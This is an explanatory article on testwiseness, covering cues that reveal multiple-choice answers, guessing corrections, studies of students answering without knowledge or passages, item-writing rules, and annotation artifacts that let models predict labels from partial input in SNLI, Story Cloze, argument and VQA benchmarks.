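# Testwiseness in Language Models and Benchmark Questions That Reveal Their Own Answers

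## What testwiseness is and how it is measured

Testwiseness is the ability to score well on a test by using features of the test itself, such as the wording of its answers, instead of knowledge of the subject. Educational psychologists have written about it since the 1940s, at first in relation to students. It now also matters for language models, because researchers often compare them on multiple-choice benchmarks, which are fixed sets of exam-style questions. A model, like a student, can pick the right answer for reasons that have little to do with the subject.

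### The parts of an item

Test makers call a multiple-choice question an item. It consists of a stem, which is the question itself, and a list of options. The option scored as correct is the key, and the others are distractors. Smith (1998), in *Multiple-Choice Answers*, reprinted an item from Ohio's high school graduation test. A car repair bill of $92.56 includes $31.72 for parts, and the rest is for 2.4 hours of labor. What was the hourly charge? The options are $60.84, $38.57, $13.22 and $25.35, and the key is $25.35.

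According to NBME's *Item-Writing Guide* (2021), a manual from a board that develops US medical licensing exams, the probability of a right answer should depend only on the test taker's expertise. People usually interpret scores as if this were true, assuming that a test taker either knows the answer or guesses blindly. A blind guess among k options is right with probability 1/k, the chance level, so someone who knows nothing should score 25% on a four-option test.

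The same assumption gives a way to subtract the lucky guesses. Suppose someone knows a share s of the answers and guesses the rest. The expected proportion correct is then p = s + (1 − s)/k, and solving for s gives

s = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

Corrected for guessing, a score of 40% on four-option items becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 20%. *STEER-ME* (2025), a benchmark of economic reasoning, applies the same correction as a penalty, giving one point for each right answer and subtracting 1/(k − 1) for each wrong one, where k is the number of options. With 40 right answers on 100 four-option items, the score is again 40 − 60/3 = 20 points. The correction matters most when the number of options varies, which is why *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark on audiovisual art, applies it item by item. A score of 40% on ten-option items would correct to 33%.

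The formula corrects only for blind guessing, though. Someone who knows none of the answers but can rule out two of the four options on every item by the options' style will get about half the items right, and their corrected score will imply that they know about a third of the material.

### The 1965 definition and its taxonomy

Millman, Bishop and Ebel (1965) defined testwiseness as a person's "capacity to utilize the characteristics and formats of the test", or of the test-taking situation, to get a high score. They considered it logically independent of knowledge of the subject. Theirs is the definition later researchers quote most, and it appeared a year after Gibb published the first experiment on testwiseness. *Constructing a New Theoretical Framework for Test Wiseness* (Nguyen, 2003) presents this definition alongside competing ones.

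Their taxonomy has four strategies that work regardless of who wrote the test and two that depend on the test's author or purpose.

| Depends on the author? | Strategy | Principles |
|---|---|---|
| No | Using time | Work fast without losing accuracy; keep to a schedule; skip or guess at items that resist a quick answer; mark items to return to; use leftover time to reconsider |
| No | Avoiding errors | Read the directions closely; work out what each item asks; ask the examiner if the rules allow it; check all answers |
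| No | Guessing | Always guess if only right answers count; guess if the penalty is milder than the full correction for chance; guess even under a full or harsher penalty after eliminating enough options |
| No | Deductive reasoning | Drop options known to be wrong; take neither or both of two options that imply each other; take at most one of two that contradict each other; prefer an option that covers two or more statements known to be true; use information from other items |
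| Yes | Considering intent | Read items in light of the author's past emphases or the test's purpose; answer as the author meant; match the expected level of sophistication; ask why a specific detail is there |
| Yes | Using cues | Learn how the author's keys differ from the distractors: in length, degree of qualification or generality, truth or falsity, place on the page, place in an ordered series, likeness or opposition to other options, stock phrasing, grammatical fit with the stem. Also weigh specific details, words such as "always", resemblances between an option and the stem, and the topic and difficulty of neighboring items |

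Only some testwiseness skills apply to language models. A benchmark usually presents its items one at a time and has no penalty for wrong answers, so time management doesn't matter and guessing can't lower the score. Models can still benefit from deducing the answer, considering the test writer's intent, and using cues in the questions.

The claim that testwiseness is independent of subject knowledge is weaker than it seems because, as Nguyen points out, nobody can drop an option "known to be wrong" without knowing something. A student who eliminates two distractors this way has earned part of the score through real knowledge, and so has a model trained on a wide range of related text. Researchers have also disagreed about the source of testwiseness. Thorndike (1951) treated it as a lasting trait of the person, while Green and Stewart (1984) considered it a by-product of general reasoning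 ability. Better items will solve the problem if badly written ones cause it, but if testwiseness is a form of reasoning, a strong enough reasoner will probably find clues in most tests, however carefully people write them.

### The main cues

A cue is a feature of an item's wording or options that helps a test-taker pick the correct answer without the knowledge the item is meant to test. Some of the examples below come from NBME, and others come from *Test-Wiseness Clues*, a study-skills handout by the Academic Enrichment & Support Center. The last two are invented.

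- Longest option: in the handout's item on Custer's defeat, the key explains how Custer split the troops into three groups too small to fight, while one distractor is just "he had sick horses".
- Grammatical mismatch with the stem: an NBME stem ends in "most likely to be an", and of the five diagnoses on offer only "asthma attack" fits.
- Words that stem and key share: a patient in an NBME item experiences the world as "unreal", and the key is "derealization".
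- Absolute words: in an NBME item on memory loss in dementia, a testwise reader crosses out "is never severe" and keeps the options that hedge.
- Similar options that rule each other out: two options in the handout both attribute the treaty of Brest-Litovsk to Austria's lead in arms production, and since they cannot both be the one right answer, neither is.
- One item giving away another: item 8 asks who discovered penicillin, and item 15 begins "After Fleming discovered penicillin".
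- Convergence: the options are "5 mg daily", "5 mg weekly", "10 mg daily" and "5 mg monthly", and the first has most in common with the rest.

Convergence means choosing the option whose elements occur most often across all the options. For example, if the options are "5 mg daily", "5 mg weekly", "5 mg monthly" and "10 mg daily", then "5 mg" occurs three times, "daily" twice, and every other element once. Adding the counts for each option gives "5 mg daily" a total of 3 + 2 = 5, "5 mg weekly" and "5 mg monthly" 4 each, and "10 mg daily" 3. A reader with no idea which drug the question concerns would choose "5 mg daily". NBME attributes this pattern to how people write distractors. They start with the correct answer and change one part at a time, so the correct answer ends up resembling all the other options. *Convergence principles* (White and Zammarelli, 1981) expressed three rules of this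 kind in set theory, applied them to two intelligence tests, and reported an experiment that supported the idea.

The car repair item is a subtler case. Each distractor comes from an error in the correct calculation: $38.57 is the whole bill divided by 2.4, $13.22 is the parts divided by 2.4, and $60.84 is the labor before any division. Dividing $60.84 by 2.4 gives the key, $25.35, but so does subtracting $13.22 from $38.57, which doesn't require knowing that the item is about a car. Convergence can also mislead. Another of Smith's items offers 2 5/8, 3 3/8, 3 7/8 and 2 7/8 inches, and counting shared elements favors the two options that end in 7/8, but the key is 2 5/8.

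Most cues are guesses of this sort about an author's habits. The exception in the list is the pair of equivalent options, which must both be wrong because only one option is right. Options that merely look alike suggest instead that one of them is right, because an author often writes one distractor as a near copy of the key. NCCPA's *Test-Wise Clues to Avoid* (2020), a sheet from the body that certifies physician assistants in the US, warns that such a pair gives examinees a 50/50 chance. The 1965 taxonomy allows for cues that point in either direction. For example, an author may make the key longer or shorter than the distractors.

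Some question-writing habits are too faint to notice in a single item. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, looked for one in two sets of university exam questions and a public set of science questions. They took each item's options, without the stem, and retrieved the Wikipedia passages closest to them in meaning. They then matched each passage to the option it most resembled and picked the option with the most passages. This method scored up to 9.0% above random guessing, so keys seem to be things that people tend to write about more. The rule can easily fail on any one item. For example, Smith has a question whose key is the Northwest Ordinance and whose distractors include the Declaration of Independence and the U.S. Constitution.

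### Hiding part of the item

The direct way to test whether a person needs the question is to cover it up and ask for an answer anyway. The machine learning counterpart is the partial-input baseline, the score of a model that sees only part of each item. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe the procedure in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. Researchers choose which part to keep, reduce every training and test example to that part, train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and score it on the reduced test set. A score well above chance means that the dataset contains artifacts, which are regularities left over from the way people made it. Many artifacts show up only in the aggregate, so reading items one by one will not reliably expose them. For multiple-choice tests, researchers normally keep only the options and call the result choices-only accuracy.

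Researchers often test large language models by prompting them with the options, without the question and without any training on the dataset. This measures something different from training a small model on the options. The small model mostly learns the habits of that dataset's question writers, whereas a prompted large model can also use what it learned in pretraining, for instance to guess the missing question and answer it. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) reports both kinds of test. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the trained model did hardly better than always giving the most common answer label, while prompted models did well, so the question writers' habits cannot be the main explanation for the prompted models' success.

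A low partial-input score is weaker evidence than a high one. Feng and colleagues showed this by rigging a dataset of sentence pairs. They put one code word in each sentence and used the combination to mark the label, so that A with B marked one label and A with F marked another. Neither word identifies the label by itself, so a model that sees only one sentence can't use the code. A model that sees both can get every label right without understanding either sentence. Two cues in the list above work the same way. A reader can match "unreal" with "derealization", or "an" with "asthma attack", only by seeing the stem and options together, so choices-only accuracy will miss both cues.

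### Memorization and position bias

A model may also do well because it saw the item and its answer during training. This is called memorization, or contamination of the training data, and detecting it requires a different check. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares each item's original wording with a paraphrase that tests the same skill. A model that has the skill should do equally well on both, so a better result on the original suggests memorization. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that rewording items from MMLU, a widely used benchmark covering 57 subjects, lowered six models' scores by an average of 7.0 percentage points overall and 19.8 points in law. Memorization probably explains much of the drop, but rewording can also remove a cue, such as a word that the stem shares with the key.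 Cues can help even when a model has not seen the item before, as with the two university exams that Zotos and colleagues used, which were private.

Position bias is a preference for an option because of its position, such as favoring "A". Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured it by moving the correct answer of every MMLU item to A, then to B, C and D, and comparing the four scores. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, the scores for the best and worst positions differed by 56.9 points when the prompt included five solved examples and by 15.3 without them. Asking it to reason step by step, again without examples, reduced the gap to 5.1 points. GPT-5.2, a far larger model, had a gap of 3.6 points when it answered directly without examples, and models that reason at length before answering showed almost no position bias. On Chinese items, however,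 GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points even with step-by-step reasoning.

A preference for answering "A" does not by itself raise a model's score. If the correct answers are spread evenly, a model that always answers "A" gets 25% on four-option items, the same as chance. It gains only if the correct answers cluster in the position it prefers, which does happen when language models write the questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports that Llama models tended to put the correct answer at A and Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, with D rare for nearly all of them. Position is then a cue, the "place on the page" of the 1965 taxonomy. A test taker who notices that the author favors B gains as much as one who already prefers B. Shuffling the options removes the advantage for both.

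## How people answer items without knowing the subject

To separate testwiseness from knowledge, Gibb wrote an exam in 1964 on which knowledge was no help. It had 70 multiple-choice items about unfamiliar history, each with a cue to its key. Yang (2000), in *Effects of Test-Wiseness upon Performance on the Test of English*, describes seven groups of ten items, one group for each cue:

- an option resembles a word in the stem
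- the distractors are absurd
- the distractors contain absolute words
- the key is more precise or more carefully qualified than the distractors
- the key is longer
- the grammar of the stem points to the key
- another item gives the answer away

A student who ignored the cues could only guess, so a score well above chance had to come from using them. Gibb trained 101 undergraduates to look for cues, and they scored significantly higher than 92 untrained undergraduates. Researchers have since used the same design on physicians, with an exam about a fictional organ.

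### How well these tests measure the skill

A test is reliable if it ranks people consistently. Alpha and KR-20, which are the same for items marked right or wrong, measure whether people who do well on some items also tend to do well on the others. Researchers can also check reliability by giving the test twice and correlating the scores. KR-20 for Gibb's test was .90 in the trained group and .72 in the untrained one. In a separate group of 70 undergraduates, the retest correlation was .64 and the alphas were .61 and .72.

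A retest correlation of .64 means that roughly 64% of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between people, and the rest is noise. That is enough to conclude that some people are better than others at answering without knowing the subject, and to compare the averages of large groups, but not to judge one student. The measurement error is 0.6 standard deviations, so a student who scores in the middle could belong anywhere from about the 12th percentile to the 88th.

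Harvill (1985) got similar results with medical content in *Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students*. The test had two forms of 24 items each, with four items for each of six cues: similar options, an umbrella term that covers the other options, information in other items that gives away the answer, convergence, the length of the key, and words shared by the stem and key. Thirty-nine entering medical students averaged 64.1% correct on one form and 65.7% on the other. Chance is at most 33% on items with three or more options, so the students found many of the cues without the special training that Gibb's better group had.

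KR-20 was .65 for each form and .79 for the two combined. The standard formula for doubling a test's length predicts the same increase, 2 × .65 / (1 + .65) = .79, so much of the unreliability came from having too few items. Harvill also reported that scores rose after students took lessons in test-taking, and that scores correlated with course grades. The correlation could mean that testwiseness earns marks in medical school, or that good students are good at both coursework and test-taking.

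The figures are also modest because testwiseness seems to be several skills. Diamond and Evans (1972), whose work Yang reviews, gave sixth-graders a separate subtest for each of five cues, and the subtests correlated at only .02 to .33. A child who noticed unusually long correct answers was hardly more likely than others to notice grammatical slips. Miller, Fuqua and Fagley (1990) analyzed the scores of 181 undergraduates on Gibb's test and found two clusters, one of surface cues such as length and grammar, and the other of subtler cues such as absurd options and giveaways.

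The skill also grows with age, up to a point. Slakter and colleagues (1970) gave 2,361 pupils in grades 5 to 11 a test that mixed 16 items solvable from cues with 28 ordinary ones. Crehan, Koehler and Slakter (1974) retested 1,049 of them. Testwiseness rose steadily from grade 5 to grade 8 and then leveled off, with no difference between boys and girls. In a later follow-up, large differences between individuals persisted into high school.

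### What test takers do when they don't know

Rogers and Bateson (1991) asked 77 high school seniors in British Columbia to think aloud while answering flawed items. The students usually began by trying to recall the answer. If that failed, the testwise ones went through the cues they knew, looking for one that fit the item. If none did, they crossed out whatever they could and guessed among the options that remained, which Rogers and Bateson call an educated guess. The number of right answers is therefore a sum of four parts:

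total = known + found through cues + educated guesses + blind guesses

Suppose a student takes 100 four-option items and knows 40 of the answers. Cues lead the student to the correct answer on another 20. On 20 more, the student rules out two options and guesses right half the time, which adds 10 correct answers. Blind guesses on the last 20 add 5, for a score of 75%. The usual correction for guessing lowers this to 67%, which is still far more than the 40% the student knew.

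Rogers and Bateson concluded that testwiseness works best when combined with some knowledge of the subject. One of their items, which Yang reused, asks about Wordsworth's poem "The Prelude" and gives its date as 1805. In one option, the poem "tells of a descent into Hell in a Model-T Ford". In another, Hemingway influenced it, and in a third, it is about the emerging African nations. The correct answer is about "the sublime" and "the beautiful". A student who has never read Wordsworth can get this right, but only by knowing roughly when Ford and Hemingway lived.

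Yang gave the item to 40 Chinese students preparing for the TOEFL, an English test that foreign applicants to North American universities take. Nine of the 23 who had scored high on a test of testwiseness chose the key, compared with two of the 17 who had scored low. Most of the low scorers used the wrong cue, looking for an option that resembled the stem. Some of the high scorers made the same mistake. One chose the African nations because a prelude introduces something and "emerging" sounded related.

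These 40 students came from a group of 390 who all took a 26-item test of testwiseness. On items with two similar options, Yang gave a point for choosing either of the other two, since the cue only rules out the similar pair. Likewise, on items with two opposite options, Yang gave a point for choosing either opposite. A blind guess therefore earns a point half the time on those items and a quarter of the time on the rest.

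| Cue | Items | Average score | Blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd options | 6 | 50.3% | 25% |
| Similar options | 6 | 66.8% | 50% |
| Opposite options | 6 | 52.1% | 50% |
| Words shared by stem and option | 5 | 44.6% | 25% |
| Absolute words | 3 | 29.3% | 25% |

Yang concluded that about 70% or more of the students could use the first three cues. This doesn't follow for opposite options. Yang computed the chance level as if only one option earned the point, and counted students as above chance if they got at least three of six items right. Blind guessers would score that high 66% of the time, and 70% of the students did. The evidence for absurd options and shared words is much stronger.

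The students did little better than chance on items they could answer by avoiding absolute words such as "always" and "never". On one item, 48% picked an option that contained such a word, and only 14% picked the key, the one option without any. Two studies from the 1970s found that Chinese pupils tended to choose these options where American pupils avoided them, although the translation of the tests may have played a part. People probably learn to avoid such options from the tests they grow up with.

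### Cues in real exams

A test made of planted cues shows what people can do, but real exams might contain few cues. Yang looked for them in a TOEFL practice test. Two judges tried to answer the listening and reading items without the question, and flagged the ones they got right by elimination. Yang then checked the flagged items against 390 students' answers. If all the distractors were equally plausible, wrong answers should have been spread evenly over them, so Yang counted an uneven spread as confirmation. By this standard, 48% to 64% of the items in the two sections were open to testwiseness, and students scored significantly higher on them than on the others.

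Rogers and Bateson had found much the same in six school-leaving exams in British Columbia, where 43% to 80% of the items were susceptible to testwiseness and average scores on those items were 9.2% to 18.4% higher. In one widely used American commercial achievement test, 20% of the items could be answered using information in another item.

These comparisons probably overstate the effect of cues. An item whose distractors fool nobody is easy both for students who know the material and for those who don't, and a gap in average scores can't be used to tell the two groups apart. Yang's testwise students did better on the susceptible TOEFL items, but they were also more knowledgeable.

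Training experiments avoid this problem. In one that Yang describes, Jeffrey Smith (1982) taught one group of high school students to use convergence and another group different test-taking skills. The first group scored significantly higher on a verbal section of the SAT, the American college admission test. Smith also gave adults a choices-only test, decades before anyone ran one on a language model. They saw the options of some items without the stems and guessed the key more often than chance would predict.

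The format of the items also matters. Suvorov tracked the eye movements of 40 learners of English during a listening test. Some items were four-option questions, while others asked for a true-or-false judgment on each of four statements. The learners used testwiseness strategies less often on the true-or-false items, which were also harder, but the strategies still had a significant effect on scores in both formats.

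Cues are one kind of item-writing flaw, which is any breach of the rules for writing sound items. Other flaws, such as a convoluted stem or a confusing negative, make an item harder. Downing (2005), in *The Effects of Violating Standard Item Writing Principles on Tests and Students*, examined four basic science exams at a medical school and found flaws in 36% to 65% of the items. The flawed items were up to 15 percentage points harder than sound items on the same material. Across the four exams, 646 students would have passed on the sound items alone, but only 575 on the flawed ones, and the students who lost out were those near the pass mark.

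*Impact of Item-Writing Flaws in Multiple-Choice Questions on Student Achievement in High-Stakes Nursing Assessments* (Tarrant and Ware, 2008) found that flawed items in ten nursing exams in Hong Kong helped weak students pass but kept strong students from getting high marks. On the full exams, 94.3% of students passed and 14.5% scored at least 80%. When only the sound items were counted, 90.6% passed and 20.9% scored at least 80%.

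The two results are compatible if the exams had different mixtures of flaws. Cues help most on questions a student can't answer from knowledge, so they mainly raise the scores of weaker students, who face more of those questions. Confusing wording can make any student lose a mark, even one who knows the answer. The share of flawed items is therefore not enough to determine whether an exam's scores are too high or too low.

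### Reading tests without the passage

Researchers can check whether people need the passage in a reading test by giving them only the questions. Preston did this in 1964, and Tuinman published a study of five major reading tests in 1973–74. People could answer many of the questions without the passage. These studies are the earliest partial-input baselines, though they tested people instead of models.

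In an experiment cited by Lee, Godwin and Drieghe, students who had not seen the passages in the Nelson-Denny, a reading test for college students, answered 44% to 47% of the questions correctly. The chance level was 20%. Even after the standard correction for guessing, their scores would be 30% to 34%. Lee and colleagues suspect that general knowledge helps, since the passages are nonfiction.

The longest argument was over the SAT. In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) found that undergraduates scored well above chance on the test's reading questions with the passages removed. The students who did best mostly had high verbal SAT scores, and questions that were hard with the passage tended to be hard without it. Katz and colleagues concluded that the section largely measured something other than reading comprehension.

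Freedle and Kostin (1994) disagreed. According to *An Improved Measure Of Reading Skill* (Sorrells and Britton, 1997), Freedle and Kostin looked for features that predicted how hard a question was when students had the passage. Of the eight features that mattered, only one belonged to the question alone, while the other seven involved the passage, such as words it shared with the options. If difficulty depends on the passage, students must be reading it. Freedle and Kostin accepted that people can often answer without the passage, but thought it unlikely that they do so in a real exam.

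Katz's group answered them in *The SAT Reading Task in Question* (1995), citing the high correlation between scores with and without the passages. That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a large vocabulary and quick reasoning would raise both scores even if every student given the passages read every word. A stronger point, also in Sorrells and Britton's account, is that students without the passage preferred the key to the distractors on more than 60% of the items. A well-made distractor should attract at least as many of these students as the key does.

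The SAT's makers introduced a revised version in 1994. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* (1999) repeated the experiment on it and again found scores far above chance, with more than 60% of the items flawed.

Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, gave able students at eight secondary schools new SAT reading questions without the passages, then asked how they had answered. The students mostly chose answers that were consistent with the other questions in the set, or used all the questions and answers together to work out what the missing passage was about. These methods also succeeded more often than the others. Working out a text's theme from fragments is close to the skill that a reading test is supposed to measure, and Powers and Wilson considered it more relevant to that skill than the alternatives.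 A high score without the passage therefore shows that the passage wasn't necessary, but not that the students exploited careless writing, for example by picking the longest option. It is similarly unclear whether a language model that picks the right option without seeing the question is exploiting careless writing.

Test makers could catch such items by trying out each new test both with and without its passages. According to *Increasing the Routine Feasibility of Passage Independence Checks for Multiple Choice Tests*, researchers have long called for this check, but not all test makers have adopted it. The best version requires a large field trial.

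### Rules for writing items

Most advice on avoiding cues comes from textbooks. Haladyna and Downing (1989), in *A Taxonomy of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Rules*, collected 43 rules from 46 textbooks and other sources. With Rodriguez, they cut the list to 31 in 2002, in *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment*. The shorter list has an answer to each of Gibb's seven cues, and to the position of the key:

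| Cue | Rule |
|---|---|
| Option resembles the stem | Don't repeat or echo words from the stem in an option |
| Absurd distractors | Make every distractor plausible, for example by using students' typical errors |
| Absolute words | Avoid "always", "never", "completely" and the like |
| More precise key | Keep the options alike in content and structure, so that the key doesn't stand out |
| Longer key | Keep the options about equal in length |
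| Grammar | Make every option fit the stem |
| Giveaway | Keep each item independent of the others |
| Position of the key | Vary it |

The evidence behind the rules is uneven. The 2002 review relied on how far 27 textbooks agreed and on 27 studies and reviews published since 1990. Much of the experimental work concerns a few format choices, such as negative stems, "none of the above" and the number of options. For many other rules, the main support is agreement among textbook authors, which is weaker evidence because they read one another. Experiments like Gibb's show that people can exploit the cues in the table, which is a good reason to remove them. But they don't measure how many points each cue is worth in an ordinary exam, where the cue may be faint and students know part of the material. Researchers have since checked AI benchmarks against a list of 19 such rules.

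The rule on the number of options is one of the best studied. *Three Options Are Optimal for Multiple-Choice Items* (Rodriguez, 2005) combined the results of 80 years of research and found that three options are usually enough. Many exams have four or five, which should make guessing harder, but going from four to three made items only slightly easier and left the reliability of the scores about the same.

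Good distractors are hard to write, and few students ever choose the third or fourth one, so it mostly adds reading time. If one of an item's four options is absurd, anyone who notices can guess among the other three, which raises their chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 33%. Items with fewer options also take less time to answer, so a test can include more of them, which covers more of the subject and makes the scores more reliable.

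Blind guessing is unlikely to produce a high score on a test of reasonable length. On 60 three-option items, a guesser with no clues can expect 20 right answers. Reaching 60% takes 36, which is more than four standard deviations above the expected score. If the wording of each item rules out one wrong option, the expected score rises to 30, and 36 is only about 1.5 standard deviations higher.

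## SNLI: predicting the label from half of the input

Natural language inference is the task of deciding how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. If the premise is true, the hypothesis must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction), or could be either (neutral). For example, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". Although the label describes a relation between two sentences, the hypothesis alone is often enough to determine it in the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), much as students could answer SAT reading questions without the passages.

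### How crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses

In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built SNLI using photo captions from Flickr as premises. They showed the captions, without the photos, to crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. For each caption, a worker wrote three new ones: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs, or roughly 230 each.

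SNLI was about a hundred times larger than similar datasets, which made it large enough to train neural networks. It became a standard test. According to the Stanford NLP Group's *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*, a page that tracks published results, the top score rose from 78.2% for the best model in the original paper to 93.1% in 2021.

The labels are mostly sound. Bowman and colleagues had four more people label about a tenth of the pairs, and the majority label matched the one the writer intended 91% of the time. The problem comes from how people write when they know which label their sentence has to fit.

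Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, looked for words that were unusually common under one label. Contradictions often contain a negation, such as "nobody", "no" or "never". "Sleeping" and "cat" are also typical of contradictions, "sleeping" because it contradicts almost any activity and "cat" probably because so many of the photos show dogs. Entailed hypotheses use general words, such as "animal" for "dog" and "instrument" for "guitar", and replace exact numbers with "some" or "at least". Neutral hypotheses add a plausible detail that the caption leaves out, such as an adjective ("tall", "sad") or a purpose.

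Length is another cue. Counting punctuation marks as words, half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral, while about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. A quick way to write an entailed sentence is to delete part of the premise, and 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", they included three model answers: "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction). The entailed sentence is more general and omits the number of dogs, and the neutral one adds a purpose. Gururangan and colleagues think the example primed the workers, which is plausible, but they had no comparison group of workers who saw a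 different example.

Hypotheses written by language models give away their labels in similar ways. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) trained a classifier on SNLI's hypotheses and tested it on hypotheses written by GPT-4. The classifier got 88% of the labels right, compared with 72% on SNLI. This suggests that the cues come from the writing task and not just from hurried workers, though GPT-4 could also have learned these habits from SNLI, which had been online for years.

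### Scores from the hypothesis alone

To measure how well these traces predict the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. It used only the words and pairs of adjacent words in each hypothesis. It got 67.0% of SNLI's labels right, while always giving the most common label scores 34.3%, close to the chance level of one third. On MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with premises from fiction, letters, phone calls and other sources, the classifier scored about 53%, compared with a baseline of 35%.

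None of the five words most typical of SNLI's contradictions appears in more than 3.2% of them, so the classifier must be combining many cues that each apply to a small share of sentences. Cruder measures predict the labels less well. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) tried to separate SNLI's labels using only six features, such as the number of negations, the amount of hedging and the length. They got 0.591 on a scale where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.

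Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a neural network. On six of them, the network was more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

| Dataset | How its makers got the pairs | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | People wrote hypotheses to order | 69.0% | 34.3% |
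| MultiNLI | People wrote hypotheses to order | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SciTail | People labeled ready-made pairs | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | People labeled ready-made pairs | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| ADD-1 | People labeled ready-made pairs | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | People labeled ready-made pairs | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | People labeled ready-made pairs | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| SPR | Software converted another dataset | 86.6% | 65.4% |
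| FN+ | Software converted another dataset | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| DPR | Software converted another dataset | 50.0% | 50.0% |

SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses were written to fit a given label, are among the three with the largest gains. Two datasets made in nearly the same way can't establish that this caused the gains, though, and the word counts are better evidence. In SNLI, for instance, Poliak and colleagues counted 52 uses of "Nobody", all in contradictions.

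The gains on other datasets had different sources. The non-entailed hypotheses in FN+ came from automatic word swaps, which often broke the grammar, as in "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked samples of 50 hypotheses that the model had labeled correctly. Of those it had labeled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of those labeled as not entailed.

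On SPR, the model correctly classified experts as sentient and a campaign as not sentient without needing the premise. Both answers are true in general, so the model wasn't exploiting careless writing.

### Stories, arguments and pictures

Researchers found the same weakness in the Story Cloze task, in which a model reads four sentences of a story and picks the better of two endings. In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier on the endings alone, and it chose correctly 72.4% of the time, where chance is 50%. As a precaution, the task's makers had the same person write both endings of each pair, so differences between writers couldn't help, and they had found that nine simple baselines scored near chance. But people write differently when they have to make an ending wrong. The wrong endings were slightly shorter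 and used more negative words, such as "hates". According to *EventGround* (2024), other researchers released a new version of the test in 2018 to correct these artifacts.

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied a test in which a model gets a claim and a reason and must choose the assumption that connects them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct assumption is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", and the incorrect one is "All other search engines redirect to Google".

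BERT, an early language model, reached 77% in its best run, only three points below the average for people without training. A version trained on only the two assumptions, without the claim or the reason, still reached 71%. One cue was the word "not", which appeared in just one of the two assumptions in 64% of the items. In those items, choosing the assumption with "not" was right 61% of the time.

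This test could be repaired unusually neatly because its writers had made each distractor support the opposite of the claim, so negating the claim turns the distractor into the key. For example, when the negated claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, the correct assumption is that all other search engines redirect to Google. Niven and Kao added a negated copy of every item. Each assumption is then the key once and a distractor once, so its wording alone can't reveal whether it is correct. On the balanced test, BERT's best score fell to 53% and its average fell to 50%, which is chance.

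Visual question answering has a similar problem. In the VQA dataset, people wrote questions about photos while looking at them, so they tended to ask about things that were there. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that answering "yes" to every question that starts with "Do you see a" scores 87%. A model trained on the questions without the images scored 48.2% overall. Always answering "yes" would have scored 27.4%, and the best model that also used the images scored 60.4%.

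Goyal and colleagues rebalanced the dataset by giving crowdworkers a question, its answer and 24 photos similar to the original, and asking them to pick a photo for which the answer would be different. A model that sees only the question gives the same answer for both photos, so it must get at least one wrong. When they tested the old models on the new data, the question-only model fell to 41.4% and the best image model to 54.2%. The question-only score stayed well above zero partly because a model can still be right about one photo in each pair, and partly because the workers couldn't find a suitable photo for 22% of the questions, since some things, such as bananas that aren't yellow, are hard to find.

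SNLI has been harder to repair. Gururangan and colleagues considered deleting the pairs that their classifier got right, but this can create new cues. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no", for example, would leave the word only in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so a classifier could use it to rule out contradiction. They suggested balancing the cues across labels instead.

Changing the writing task hasn't clearly worked either. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) tried several new procedures, and models did worse from the hypothesis alone, but this may be because the new data was of lower quality. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), crowdworkers wrote hypotheses intended to fool a model, over three increasingly difficult rounds. Hypothesis-only models did poorly on the resulting data. But in the last two rounds, RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, did hardly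 any better with both sentences than with the hypothesis alone, so the low hypothesis-only scores aren't evidence that models were making good use of the premise.

### Whether models ignore the premise

A high score on SNLI doesn't by itself show whether a model uses the premise or relies only on the cues. The experiments on this question used models from 2017 to 2023, which are much weaker than current ones, so their scores are out of date. The reasoning still matters for the choices-only tests that researchers now run on large language models.

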